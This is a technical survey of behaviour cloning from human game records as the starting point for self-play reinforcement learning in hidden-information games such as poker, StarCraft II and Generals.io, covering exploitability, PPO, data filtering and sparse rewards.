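# Behaviour cloning from human play as the starting point for self-play reinforcement learning in imperfect-information games

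## Hidden-information games, self-play and behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning followed by self-play is a two-stage way of training programs to play games. In the first stage, a neural network learns from recorded games to predict the move that a person, or sometimes an older program, made in each position. In the second stage, the network plays against copies of itself, and reinforcement learning makes the moves that lead to wins more likely. The method became widely known through Go, a board game in which both players see everything. Researchers have since used it for games with hidden information, such as the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, competitive Pokémon battles and the seven-player board game Diplomacy. Hidden information changes what counts as good play and removes some of the reasons for trusting self-play.

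### What the players cannot see

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2026) defines an imperfect-information game as one in which a player knows something that another does not, or two players act at the same time. Poker qualifies because players hold private cards, and rock-paper-scissors qualifies because the players choose at the same time. Chess and Go have neither feature.

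An information set is the set of all true game states that a player cannot tell apart given what they have seen. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of poker, where a player knows everything except the opponent's cards, so the states in an information set differ only in which cards the opponent holds. In chess, every information set contains a single position. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, gives each legal move $a$ a probability based on the player's observations $o$. Because the player cannot distinguish the states in an information set, the policy must assign the same probabilities in all of them.

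In a hidden-information game, the value of a move depends on the hidden state and on how the opponent tends to play. If a poker opponent bets heavily only with strong cards, a heavy bet is a good reason to fold. If the opponent also bluffs occasionally, the same bet in the same position is much weaker evidence of strong cards. A player therefore has to use the opponent's tendencies to judge how likely each hidden state is, and has to remember that their own bets reveal information in the same way.

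### Equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game in which good play must be random. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who notices and switches to paper, and a player who merely favours rock still loses on average to one who always plays paper. The only policy an opponent cannot exploit is to choose each move at random with probability one third.

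A best response to a policy is any counter-policy that earns as much as possible against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. It is a sensible target in a two-player zero-sum game, where the players' interests are exactly opposed. All equilibria of such a game have the same expected result, called the value of the game, and a player who follows any of them does at least that well on average against any opponent. The guarantee loses much of its meaning with more than two players or with players who cooperate, as Schmid and colleagues concede about their own method. This limitation matters for Diplomacy and for the cooperative card game Hanabi.

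Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies falls short of equilibrium:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac{B_1(\pi_2)+B_2(\pi_1)}{2}$$

Here $B_1(\pi_2)$ is the most player 1 could earn on average against $\pi_2$ with any policy, and $B_2(\pi_1)$ is the most player 2 could earn against $\pi_1$. The formula gives the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays each seat half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If both players always choose rock, exploitability is 1, the worst possible. If both choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper wins half its rounds and loses a quarter, so exploitability is 0.25. If both choose each move a third of the time, exploitability is 0.

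In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy only breaks even on average, even against a weak opponent. Larger games contain many moves that are plain mistakes, so an equilibrium policy can gain from opponents who make them. Rudolph and colleagues observe that policies with low exploitability in complex games usually win reliably in practice.

Computing exploitability exactly is infeasible for most games of interest, because finding a best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) put two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about $10^{14}$ decision points, at the edge of feasibility. The no-limit version has about $10^{160}$. They instead freeze the policy under test and use reinforcement learning to train a second agent, the exploiter, against it. Because the policy is frozen, the exploiter faces an ordinary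 single-player learning problem. Its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, since a perfect best response would win at least as much.

Results against other programs are a poor replacement for this test. Timbers and colleagues trained a standard reinforcement-learning agent on Leduc poker, a toy version with six cards. It lost 0.72 per game to a near-equilibrium opponent but 2.39 per game to an exact best response, slightly more than a player who moves at random loses to a best response. Exploitability also doesn't distinguish a strong chess program with one obscure losing line from a program that always resigns, because both are maximally exploitable, so it is useful to know how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win.

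### Self-play and its cycles

In self-play the learner supplies its own opponents. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes the simplest version as a loop in which the agent trains against a fixed copy of itself until it beats the copy, and the improved agent then replaces the copy. This keeps the opponent at about the right strength. Against a much weaker opponent, the learner wins nearly every game whatever it does, so the results carry almost no information about which moves were better.

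The loop rests on the assumption that an agent which beats its latest predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This is false in games like rock-paper-scissors. In the standard illustration, which appears in DeepMind's post on its StarCraft II program, *AlphaStar* (2019), an agent that prefers rock is followed by one that prefers paper, then one that prefers scissors, then one that prefers rock again. Each agent beats the one before it, yet exploitability never falls. Balduzzi and colleagues note that such cycles often arise in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information.

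Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, observed the failure in Leduc poker. They ran DQN, which learns a value for each move and plays the highest-valued one, so it cannot randomise its play except when exploring. The resulting policy was highly exploitable, and averaging its behaviour over training did not bring it near an equilibrium.

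Self-play has another difficulty, which Go shares: the reward is sparse. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), AlphaGo's reward was zero at every step until the game ended, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network learned by policy gradient, which adjusts its weights to make every move by the winning side slightly more likely and every move by the losing side slightly less likely. Blunders in won games therefore gain probability along with the good moves. Separating the two requires averaging over a great many games, and the longer the game, the harder it is to detect any one move's effect on the result.

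### The PPO objective

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several learning steps from each batch of play, and the plain policy gradient often made destructively large changes when they tried. PPO works with the ratio

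$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid o_t)}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $a_t$ is the move played at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the player had observed, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that played the games in the batch. The ratio starts at 1. The clipped objective, which training maximises, is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ g_t\big)\Big]$$

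$\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the batch. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the move turned out than the policy's usual play from that position. The cap $g_t$ equals $(1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t$ when the advantage is positive and $(1-\epsilon)\hat{A}_t$ when it is negative, so the objective does not increase when the ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$ for a good move or falls below $1-\epsilon$ for a bad one. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

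Suppose the old policy chose a move 10% of the time and the move has a positive advantage. With clipping at 0.2, raising its probability improves the objective up to 12% and adds nothing beyond that. For a move with a negative advantage, lowering the probability stops helping at 8%. The objective uses the smaller of the capped and uncapped terms, so if an update has pushed the good move down to 5%, the uncapped term applies and the full incentive to restore the move remains. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit.

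The advantage comes from the critic, a network or network head $V(o)$ that predicts the expected result from a position. Its basic ingredient is

$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(o_{t+1})-V(o_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, usually just under 1, discounts later rewards. With no reward before the end of the game and $\gamma$ set to 1, $\delta_t$ is simply the change in the critic's forecast. A move after which the forecast rises from 0.1 to 0.3 scores 0.2, long before anyone has won. PPO adds up the present and later values of $\delta$, shrinking each further step by a factor $\gamma\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel and what remains is the final result minus the forecast at the time of the move, which is honest but noisy. Smaller values of $\lambda$ cut the noise and lean harder on the critic, so a bad critic does more damage.

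The complete objective has two more terms:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t(\theta)-c_1\big(V_\theta(o_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2+c_2\,S[\pi_\theta](o_t)\Big]$$

The squared term trains the critic towards the observed returns $V_t^{\text{targ}}$. $S$ is the entropy of the policy, $-\sum_a\pi(a\mid o)\log\pi(a\mid o)$, which is largest when all moves are equally likely and zero when one move has all the probability. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ weight these two terms.

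Schulman and colleagues included the entropy bonus in PPO to keep the learner exploring. In a hidden-information game it also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single predictable move, which may be why PPO does better in such games than theory led people to expect. Rudolph and colleagues compared PPO and two similar policy-gradient algorithms with specialised methods that have convergence proofs, which most researchers had assumed for a decade were necessary. Such methods include fictitious play (training against a mixture of past policies), double oracle (training against the equilibrium mixture over the policies found so far) and counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard technique in poker. They measured exact exploitability in five games with millions of information sets each, including a version of Liar's Dice and variants of tic-tac-toe with concealed moves. Over 7000 training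 runs, none of the specialised methods outperformed the policy-gradient algorithms.

One explanation they offer is that earlier comparisons used too little entropy, with settings that suit single-player problems. They caution that four of the five games resemble one another, each specialised family had a single representative, and training stopped at 10 million steps. None of the games is close to StarCraft II in size.

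### Copying recorded moves

Behaviour cloning needs no rewards and no opponent. Given $N$ recorded decisions, each a pair of an observation $o_n$ and the move $a_n$ that the demonstrator made, training minimises

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(a_n\mid o_n)$$

The loss is 0.69 for a recorded move to which the network gave probability 0.5, and 4.6 for one to which it gave 0.01. The policy trained with this loss is the clone. The loss does not take winning into account, so a blunder in the records counts as much as a brilliant move.

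The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the demonstrators' frequencies, so in hidden-information games the clone learns to mix its moves but also copies the demonstrators' biases. Suppose the demonstrators in rock-paper-scissors play rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. The clone will mix in the same proportions, and its exploitability, the average loss per round to the best opponent, will be 0.25, compared with 1 for any fixed choice. That best opponent always plays paper, so a naive self-play learner that moves all the way to the best response raises its own exploitability from 0.25 to 1. Fine-tuning, the further training of the clone, can therefore undo the benefit of cloning unless something restrains it.

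Most such restraints use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes its value. For example, if $p$ splits two moves 50/50 and $q$ splits them 90/10, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.51 and $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.37. If $q$ gives zero probability to a move that $p$ sometimes plays, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite.

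Up to a constant, the cloning loss is the KL divergence from the demonstrators' move frequencies to the network's probabilities. Schulman and colleagues tried a KL penalty between the old and new policies as an alternative to clipping, but it scored somewhat lower, 0.74 at best on the robotics tasks. An entropy bonus is also equivalent, up to a constant, to a penalty on the KL divergence from the policy to uniform random play. The self-play methods in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) add a similar penalty to PPO, which pulls the learner towards either the uniform policy or a slow-moving average of its own weights. If the clone is the reference instead, the penalty becomes a KL anchor, which keeps the learner near human play.

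### From AlphaGo to AlphaStar

AlphaGo set the pattern for cloning human play and then improving through self-play. Silver and colleagues trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier work. They copied its weights into a second network and improved that one by policy gradient, with opponents drawn at random from its own earlier versions. The fine-tuned network won more than 80% of its games against the clone. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, while the previous best network trained only on recorded moves had won 11%. However, the clone guided AlphaGo's tree search better than the fine-tuned network did. The researchers presumed this was because people consider a varied handful of promising moves, while reinforcement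 learning settles on the single best.

A year later, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the same laboratory trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. They started from random weights and trained its network to predict the choices of its own tree search. For comparison, they trained an identical network on human moves. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

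But the comparison network never had a self-play stage, so the experiment does not compare a fine-tuned clone with a random start. AlphaGo Master provides a closer comparison. It used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but with human data, and a larger version of Zero beat it by 89 games to 11 after 40 days of training. However, Master also used hand-designed input features, so it is unclear how much the human games contributed to its defeat.

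The result also does not carry over directly to games with hidden information, because the Monte Carlo tree search at the centre of AlphaGo Zero's training is not sound in them, as Schmid and colleagues point out. DeepMind used human data again when it turned to StarCraft II. In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues presented AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its agents all began as clones of human players, and AlphaStar ended above 99.8% of ranked humans.

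AlphaStar's success does not show how much starting from a clone of human play helps in a hidden-information game, compared with starting from random weights with the same amount of play and computing. It also does not show whether the gain lasts as the budget grows or fades, as the head start from human play in Go did within a day.

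## Building the cloned policy from recorded games

A clone can copy only what its records contain, so how well it plays depends largely on how those records are chosen and prepared. A well-documented example is Generals.io, a browser game in which two players grow armies on a grid and each tries to capture the other's general, a single home cell. Players see only their own cells, the cells next to them, and a scoreboard of the opponent's total land and troops. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) cloned human players from the game's stored replays and then improved the clone through self-play. Straka (2026) later published a walkthrough of the project, including its mistakes, in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*.

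### Rebuilding what each player saw

Replay files seldom contain what the players saw. A StarCraft II replay lists both players' actions and a random seed, so a program has to rerun the game to recover the observations. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) reports that this takes about two days on a 16-thread processor for some 18,000 replays. Each game yields two training sequences, one from each side. Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, turned 1.4 million StarCraft II games into 2.8 million sequences this way.

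Replaying a recorded game reproduces the complete state, including both armies. Researchers must remove from each player's sequence everything that player could not see, because the clone would learn to rely on this information and won't have it when it plays. Suppose a Generals.io player finds the enemy general on turn 60, retreats, and attacks it on turn 100. A network that sees the whole map can predict the attack by learning that armies march towards the general. This rule fits the records well but is useless in a real game, where fog covers the general. A network that gets only the player's view has to learn how people search for the general and remember where it was.

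Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) accepted the consequences of this rule in an early attempt to clone human play in StarCraft II. They also trained their network to predict the winner from what one player could see. If the opponent has secretly built the perfect counter to that player's army, the network overrates the player's chances, as a person with the same information would.

The critic can use information hidden from the agent, because the agent needs the critic only during training. Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar's critic the opponent's observations during reinforcement learning. Against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of their games on average, compared with 22% when the critic received only the agent's own observations.

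The opposite mistake is to leave out something the player did know. Most public poker records show only the shared cards and the hands that players revealed at the end. Folded hands are missing, so a clone trained on these records couldn't learn which hands to fold. *Team of Rivals* (Shapira, Rom and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 10,000 six-player hands of no-limit Texas hold'em that include everyone's cards. They came from the matches in which Pluribus, a poker program that learned by self-play, beat human experts. After dropping players with too few hands, the researchers had eight experts and 67,034 decisions, a very small dataset compared with those for StarCraft II.

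Pokémon records require some guesswork. In the official tournament format, each player has two Pokémon in play, and both players choose their moves simultaneously. For *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected more than 700,000 battle logs from Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator. Each log lists only the changes a neutral observer would see, so the researchers replayed the changes through their own software to approximate each position and choice. They kept only battles with open team sheets, which reveal nearly everything about both teams except exact statistics. The logs still omit some choices, such as the order given to a Pokémon that faints before it acts.

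The recorded actions also need processing before training. In StarCraft II, the same right-click command attacks when used on an enemy and sets a gathering point when used on the player's own base. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, had to separate such cases. Mathieu and colleagues discarded every step at which the player did nothing and made the waiting time part of each action. An average game has about 15,000 internal steps, and dropping the idle ones made the sequences 12 times shorter.

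### Which games to keep

Straka downloaded 347,000 Generals.io replays, and many were useless. In some, neither player tried to win, and the game ran for up to twenty thousand moves with both sides idle. With these games included, the most common move was to do nothing, and the clone learned to do nothing because the cloning loss doesn't depend on who wins.

The filters kept games that used the newest version of the rules, ended within 500 turns (1,000 moves), and had each player moving on at least 80% of their turns. At least one player also had to have a rating of 70 stars or more. Straka tried several rating thresholds, and this one gave the best clone. This left 16,320 games, under 5% of the original set, with about 9 million moves.

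In StarCraft II, strict filtering made the clone worse. Mathieu and colleagues started with games by players whose matchmaking rating was above 3,500, the top 22%. They tested each clone against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat:

| Training data | Sequences | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings above 3,500, wins and losses | 2,776,466 | 84% |
| Ratings above 6,000, wins and losses | 64,894 | 65% |
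| Ratings above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | 51% |
| Ratings above 3,500, then fine-tuning on wins above 6,200 | 2,776,466, then 21,836 | 89% |

They trained only one network per row because of the cost, but the differences between rows are large. Their explanation is that a small set of excellent games covers too few situations. A network trained on a random tenth of the full set did almost as well as one trained on all of it, and performance dropped sharply only below that. The wins-only filter may also have hurt because winners spend less time in bad positions and so give fewer examples of how to defend one.

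Two differences from StarCraft II could explain why the strict threshold worked in Generals.io. The raw Generals.io replays included a lot of junk, while the StarCraft II researchers had already dropped the weakest 78% of players. A StarCraft II player also has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, compared with hundreds in Generals.io, so a StarCraft II clone needs far more examples to cover them.

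Training on all the games and then fine-tuning on the best ones gets much of the benefit of both a large dataset and strong play. AlphaStar's StarCraft II clones were trained this way, and fine-tuning on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200 raised the win rate against a built-in bot from 87% to 96% in one match-up. Angliss and colleagues did not fine-tune their Pokémon clone on stronger games. Their software can filter by rating and keep only the winner's moves, but they used neither filter, so the clone learned from players of every level. The AlphaStar results suggest that fine-tuning on the strongest games might have improved it.

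Mathieu and colleagues used weaker games in another way, by giving the network the player's rating as an input during training. When the clone plays, they set the rating to its highest value to get the moves that the best players would make.

Researchers can also change the weight of individual moves. Han and colleagues trained a clone on 309,571 games between players of Zerg, one of StarCraft II's three factions. Without reweighting, the clone won 68% of its games against a built-in bot. They then cut the weight of "do nothing" to a fifth and of the right-click command to a quarter, and multiplied the weight of rare commands by up to ten. The win rate rose to 85%, and fine-tuning on 1,500 games with a top player raised it to 90%. A clone trained with these weights no longer makes each move as often as people do. For example, if people wait half the time, and waiting has a weight of 0.2 while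 every other move has a weight of 1, the best-fitting clone waits one time in six.

### Giving the clone a memory

Even with the right observations, the clone often can't predict a human player's move from a single moment, because the move depends on what the player saw earlier. Its input needs to preserve that information.

The Generals.io clone uses memory planes, which are extra layers of the map that a program fills in by fixed rules. They record where the player has seen castles and generals, which cells the player has explored, which cells the opponent must have seen, and the last seven moves by each side. They don't record when the player saw an area or how many troops were there, so old and recent sightings look the same. Straka chose this method for speed, since a network that learns its own memory has to process a game in order, which slows every round of training.

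The Pokémon clone can use frame stacking, which gives the network the last several positions together. A transformer, a type of network that weighs the elements of a sequence against one another, then learns which past turns matter. AlphaStar, TStarBot-X and the poker clones use an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal summary at every step.

Adding memory to a clone does not always make it play better. In Mathieu and colleagues' tests, a clone with an LSTM won 70% of its games against the built-in opponent, while a clone with no memory won 84%, even though the LSTM clone predicted human moves better. A clone with a transformer memory won 85% after the same amount of training and 89% after twice as much, while the clone without memory had stopped improving.

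Mathieu and colleagues were surprised by the LSTM result and did not explain it. One possibility is that StarCraft II players often repeat a command several times, so a network that remembers the last command can predict the next without using information about the battle. That would make it predict better but play worse. The researchers found a similar problem with one input, the map location of the previous command, and removed it because it caused too much overfitting. The memoryless clone also benefits because a StarCraft II player's own buildings and units stay visible, so the current position already shows much of the plan.

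### Training and testing

In Generals.io, the network gives every cell on the map nine scores, one for passing and eight for moving all or half of the troops in each of four directions. Training took three hours on one H100 graphics processor. A second output learned to predict the winner. Cloning does not need this output, but it gives reinforcement learning a partly trained critic.

StarCraft II has too many actions to score one by one, so Mathieu and colleagues split each action into seven parts. The network chooses what to do, how long to wait before the next action, whether to queue the command, whether to repeat it, which units should act, which unit they should target, and where on the map. Each choice depends on the earlier ones:

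$$\pi(a\mid o)=\prod_{i=1}^{7}\pi(a^{i}\mid a^{1},\dots,a^{i-1},o)$$

Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the cloning loss becomes seven ordinary prediction losses added together.

Researchers set aside whole games to test a clone's predictions fairly, because neighbouring positions from one game are nearly identical. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained on 90% of their 800,000 replays and tested on positions from the rest. Their best network predicted the correct type of command 38% of the time, and the correct type was among its top five predictions 88% of the time.

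Prediction accuracy is a poor measure of playing strength. Shapira and colleagues found that their poker clones matched the human's choice of action in 80% to 87% of decisions. In a more detailed check, the clones predicted 98% of folds, often the easiest decision, but only 65% of raises. The most accurate clone also earned less per hand than two clones with accuracy below 84%, although the differences were small.

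Researchers therefore also have the clone play games. They can then adjust the temperature, which controls how strongly the policy favours its most likely moves. With temperature $\beta$, the clone plays each move with probability proportional to $\pi(a\mid o)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.8$, a move with a 10% chance against a 90% alternative drops to 6%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the win rate of Mathieu and colleagues' clone from 84% to 88%, probably because it played fewer of the odd moves that few people make.

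### Mixed styles

Recorded players do not all play alike, and a clone can blend them into a policy that plays like none of them. Suppose a game has two rounds, and a player can bluff or play honestly in each. Half the players bluff in both rounds and half in neither, so half the recorded moves in each round are bluffs. A clone that has no memory and cannot tell the two groups apart will bluff with probability 0.5 in each round.

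| Sequence | Human players | Clone without memory | Clone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff, bluff | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Bluff, honest | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Honest, bluff | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Honest, honest | 50% | 25% | 50% |

Half of the clone's games follow a sequence that no human plays. The mismatch grows with the number of rounds, and over ten rounds only one game in 512 would match either human style. Even so, no memoryless policy has a lower cloning loss. In the bluffing game, the blend may do no harm, since it is harder to predict than the humans are. It is harmful when later moves depend on earlier ones, as when a player saves resources for a late attack but then attacks early.

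A clone that remembers the first round does not blend play styles, because its first move indicates which kind of player it is imitating and it repeats that choice in the second round. Labelling each record "bluffer" or "honest" also lets the clone learn the two styles separately, and the researcher can then choose between them. With memory alone, the clone's first move still picks a style at random. Angliss and colleagues suspect that their Pokémon clone blends styles. They suggest a network with a hidden variable for play style, so that it no longer learns "a single averaged policy".

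AlphaStar used a much more detailed label, the statistic $z$, which Vinyals and colleagues extracted from each replay. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The clone learned to predict moves from both the observations and $z$. In 10% of cases they set $z$ to zero, so that the clone could also play without it. To make the clone follow a particular human strategy, they gave it the $z$ from a game in which someone used that strategy.

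This label contains information from the future, which is mostly legitimate because a player usually knows their own plan. However, players also change plans in response to what they discover, so $z$ can partly reflect the opponent's hidden choices. A clone with a fixed $z$ may therefore stick to a plan that the human player adopted for reasons that don't apply in the current game.

Han and colleagues also used $z$, but they wanted stronger specialists. They fine-tuned a separate copy of their general clone on each of six subsets of games, each containing a particular unit or strategy, such as the flying Mutalisk or an early attack with workers. The resulting clones later served as starting points for exploiters.

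Shapira and colleagues applied the idea to individual people in their poker agent, Havoc. They had only about 4,200 hands from each expert, and clones trained on one expert's hands alone played badly. They therefore trained one clone on all the experts, froze its recurrent layer, and fine-tuned the final layer on one expert at a time. The eight resulting clones differ only on hard decisions. A ninth network, trained by reinforcement learning, selects which clone makes each decision.

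Havoc earned 0.013 per hand against Pluribus's clone and a rotating set of the expert clones. The best single expert's clone earned 0.012, so picking the right expert would have achieved most of the gain over a typical clone. Havoc switches between experts about twice in a hand with four decisions, so it plays sequences that no single human would. Unlike the accidental blend in the bluffing game, these sequences come from a network that learned which switches win money.

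### Programs as demonstrators

A scripted program can also supply the games. In bridge, researchers have cloned the bidding of WBridge5, a program that has won the world computer championship several times. A program can play as many games as researchers need. It never sits idle, and they can log exactly what it knew at each decision, so filtering the games and reconstructing what the player knew become almost trivial.

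The drawback is that a program with fixed rules has only one style, so its clone is never trained on the situations that other styles create. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues describe the hand-written opponents built into StarCraft II as "fairly narrow and thus easily exploitable", and a clone of such an opponent would have the same weakness.

Cloning a single style has some value in bridge. Partners use bids as a code to describe their cards, and human partnerships use different codes. A clone trained on many human pairs may blend contradictory codes, while a clone of WBridge5 learns one consistent code but will misread a partner who uses another.

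Cloning a strong program can produce a better player than cloning humans with the same method. Shapira and colleagues applied their two-stage procedure to Pluribus's recorded hands. In 6,000 simulated hands, the Pluribus clone earned 0.007 per hand, more than any of the eight human clones, which ranged from −0.017 to 0.005. It predicted Pluribus's choices no more accurately than the human clones predicted their players' choices, so the advantage came from the demonstrator. The ranking depends on the opponents, and the Pluribus clone lost money once Havoc joined the table.

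### Why the clone stops near its demonstrators' level

Clones fall short partly because their errors compound. A mistake takes the clone to a position that appears less often in the human games it learned from, where another mistake is more likely. Suppose a clone strays from familiar play with a probability of 0.1% at each move. Over a 500-move game, it would spend an average of half a move in unfamiliar positions if it always recovered immediately, and about 107 moves if it never recovered. Learning from strong players makes this worse in one respect, because they rarely blunder and so rarely show how to recover. Opponents can also deliberately push the clone into unfamiliar positions.

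The other reason is that the loss carries no information about which moves were good. A clone can play slightly better than its average demonstrator, because one person's unusual mistake has little weight against everyone else's usual choice. But if most people make the same mistake, the clone makes it too, and it has no way to find a strong move that nobody played.

Imitation alone took the Generals.io clone to roughly the top 150 players on the public ladder. Its rating was 61 stars, although every game in its training data had at least one player with 70 or more. In Straka and Schmid's comparison of bots, the clone had an Elo rating of 1874, compared with 2018 for Human.exe, the strongest hand-written bot, and 1710 and 1500 for two older bots, HASP and Flobot. These ratings imply that the clone should beat Flobot about 90% of the time and Human.exe about 30%. Straka and Schmid also describe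 the clone as very narrow and easy to exploit, a weakness that an average over ordinary games can hide.

AlphaStar's clones had far more data, but they too were much weaker than the best players they imitated. Their average rating on the official StarCraft II ladder was 3,699, above 84% of human players. This is near the bottom of the range in the main training set, which contained only players rated above 3,500. It is also about 2,500 points below the players whose winning games they were fine-tuned on.

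## How a clone makes sparse rewards reachable

A clone plays well below its best demonstrators but far above chance, which matters when reinforcement learning begins because self-play can only strengthen moves the learner has tried. When hundreds of moves are legal and the only reward comes at the end of the game, a random player may never complete a winning sequence and so have nothing to learn from.

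### The odds of completing a long sequence

Suppose a win needs 15 suitable moves in a row, and each time 2 of the 500 legal moves are suitable. A player who chooses uniformly at random picks a suitable move with probability 0.004, so the chance of completing the sequence is

$$0.004^{15}\approx 1.1\times10^{-36}$$

Now suppose a clone picks a suitable move 40% of the time. It goes wrong more often than right, but its chance is

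$$0.4^{15}\approx 1.1\times10^{-6}$$

which is about one success in 930,000 attempts. The clone is 100 times likelier to choose well at each move, and over 15 moves that advantage compounds to a factor of $10^{30}$.

A large training run can include millions of attempts, so the clone will produce some wins, and each improvement makes further wins more likely. If training raises the share of suitable moves from 40% to 50%, the clone completes the sequence about once in 33,000 attempts, 28 times as often as before. The same relative improvement in the random player, from 0.4% to 0.5%, still leaves its chance of success at about $10^{-35}$.

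The odds are better in a real game, which offers many chances to begin a winning sequence. With 1,000 attempts per game, the clone would win about one game in 930, while the random player's chance would still be $10^{-33}$. Most games also have many winning paths, but the random player would need $10^{30}$ times as many to match the clone. The calculation may overstate the clone's chances because it treats the clone's choices as independent, and a clone that drifts into unfamiliar positions may do worse as the sequence goes on. If its rate per choice were 30%, it would succeed only once in 70 million attempts.

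In self-play, someone often wins even when both players move at random, but the reward then depends mostly on which player blundered last. The calculation applies best to games in which a player has to construct a win, and much less to card games that are scored after every deal.

Random play can also teach an agent to avoid a move it needs to win. In Pommerman, players on a grid try to blow each other up with bombs. According to *Pommerman* (2018), neither DQN nor PPO learned to play successfully against the default opponent without very large batches of play and a shaped reward, which gives points for intermediate progress. One reason is that laying a bomb is correlated with losing, although nobody can win without bombs.

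This can trap a learner, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose a player who never lays bombs wins 20% of games, one who lays a bomb and gets clear wins 50%, and one who fails to get clear always loses. A random player that gets clear 10% of the time wins only 5% of the games in which it lays a bomb, so reinforcement learning trains it to stop laying them. A clone that gets clear 80% of the time wins 40% of such games, so the same algorithm trains it to lay more.

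### Sparse and shaped rewards compared

If a clone helps because rewards are rare, its advantage should shrink when rewards come often. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) tested this in a simulation of Klask, a tabletop game in which each player steers a peg with a magnet under the board and tries to knock a ball into the other's goal. An episode also ends if a peg falls into a goal. They trained PPO from either random weights or a clone, using either a sparse reward for goals only or a dense reward that also gave points for things like touching the ball. They trained five agents for each of the four combinations, then had each agent play 1,000 episodes against a fixed opponent.

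With the sparse reward, agents that started from a clone dropped the peg into their own goal in 13% of episodes, compared with 34% for agents with a random start. They also scored slightly more, 0.138 goals per episode against 0.123. Two of the five runs from a random start lost the peg this way in about half their episodes, while no run from a clone did so in more than 24%. With the dense reward, Sohm and colleagues detected no difference between the two starts.

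This evidence for the argument is direct, because only the reward and the starting weights changed, but it is limited. Runs varied so much that only the difference in episode length, 136 steps against 98, was statistically clear. The sparse reward left out the separate penalty for losing a peg, so the agent may have got a habit from the clone rather than from the reward. Klask also has no hidden information, and its episodes last at most five seconds.

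Indian Rummy, a card game with hidden hands, is a similar case. Players can finish only when all 13 of their cards form valid groups, which random play almost never achieves. *IRumAI* (2026) describes training with a shaped reward based on the cards left ungrouped. The run from random weights at first lagged behind the run from a clone, but the two were comparable by update 7,000. There was only one run of each, so the comparison is only weak support for the argument. Shaping also sped up early training in Generals.io, although the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) became superhuman without shaping.

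### Skill, positions and opponents

A clone may help in three ways from the first game of self-play. It has basic control skills, such as moving units without wasting them. It reaches positions where strategic choices matter. It also faces a plausible opponent, because it plays a copy of itself. Comparing a cloned start with a random start does not separate these effects.

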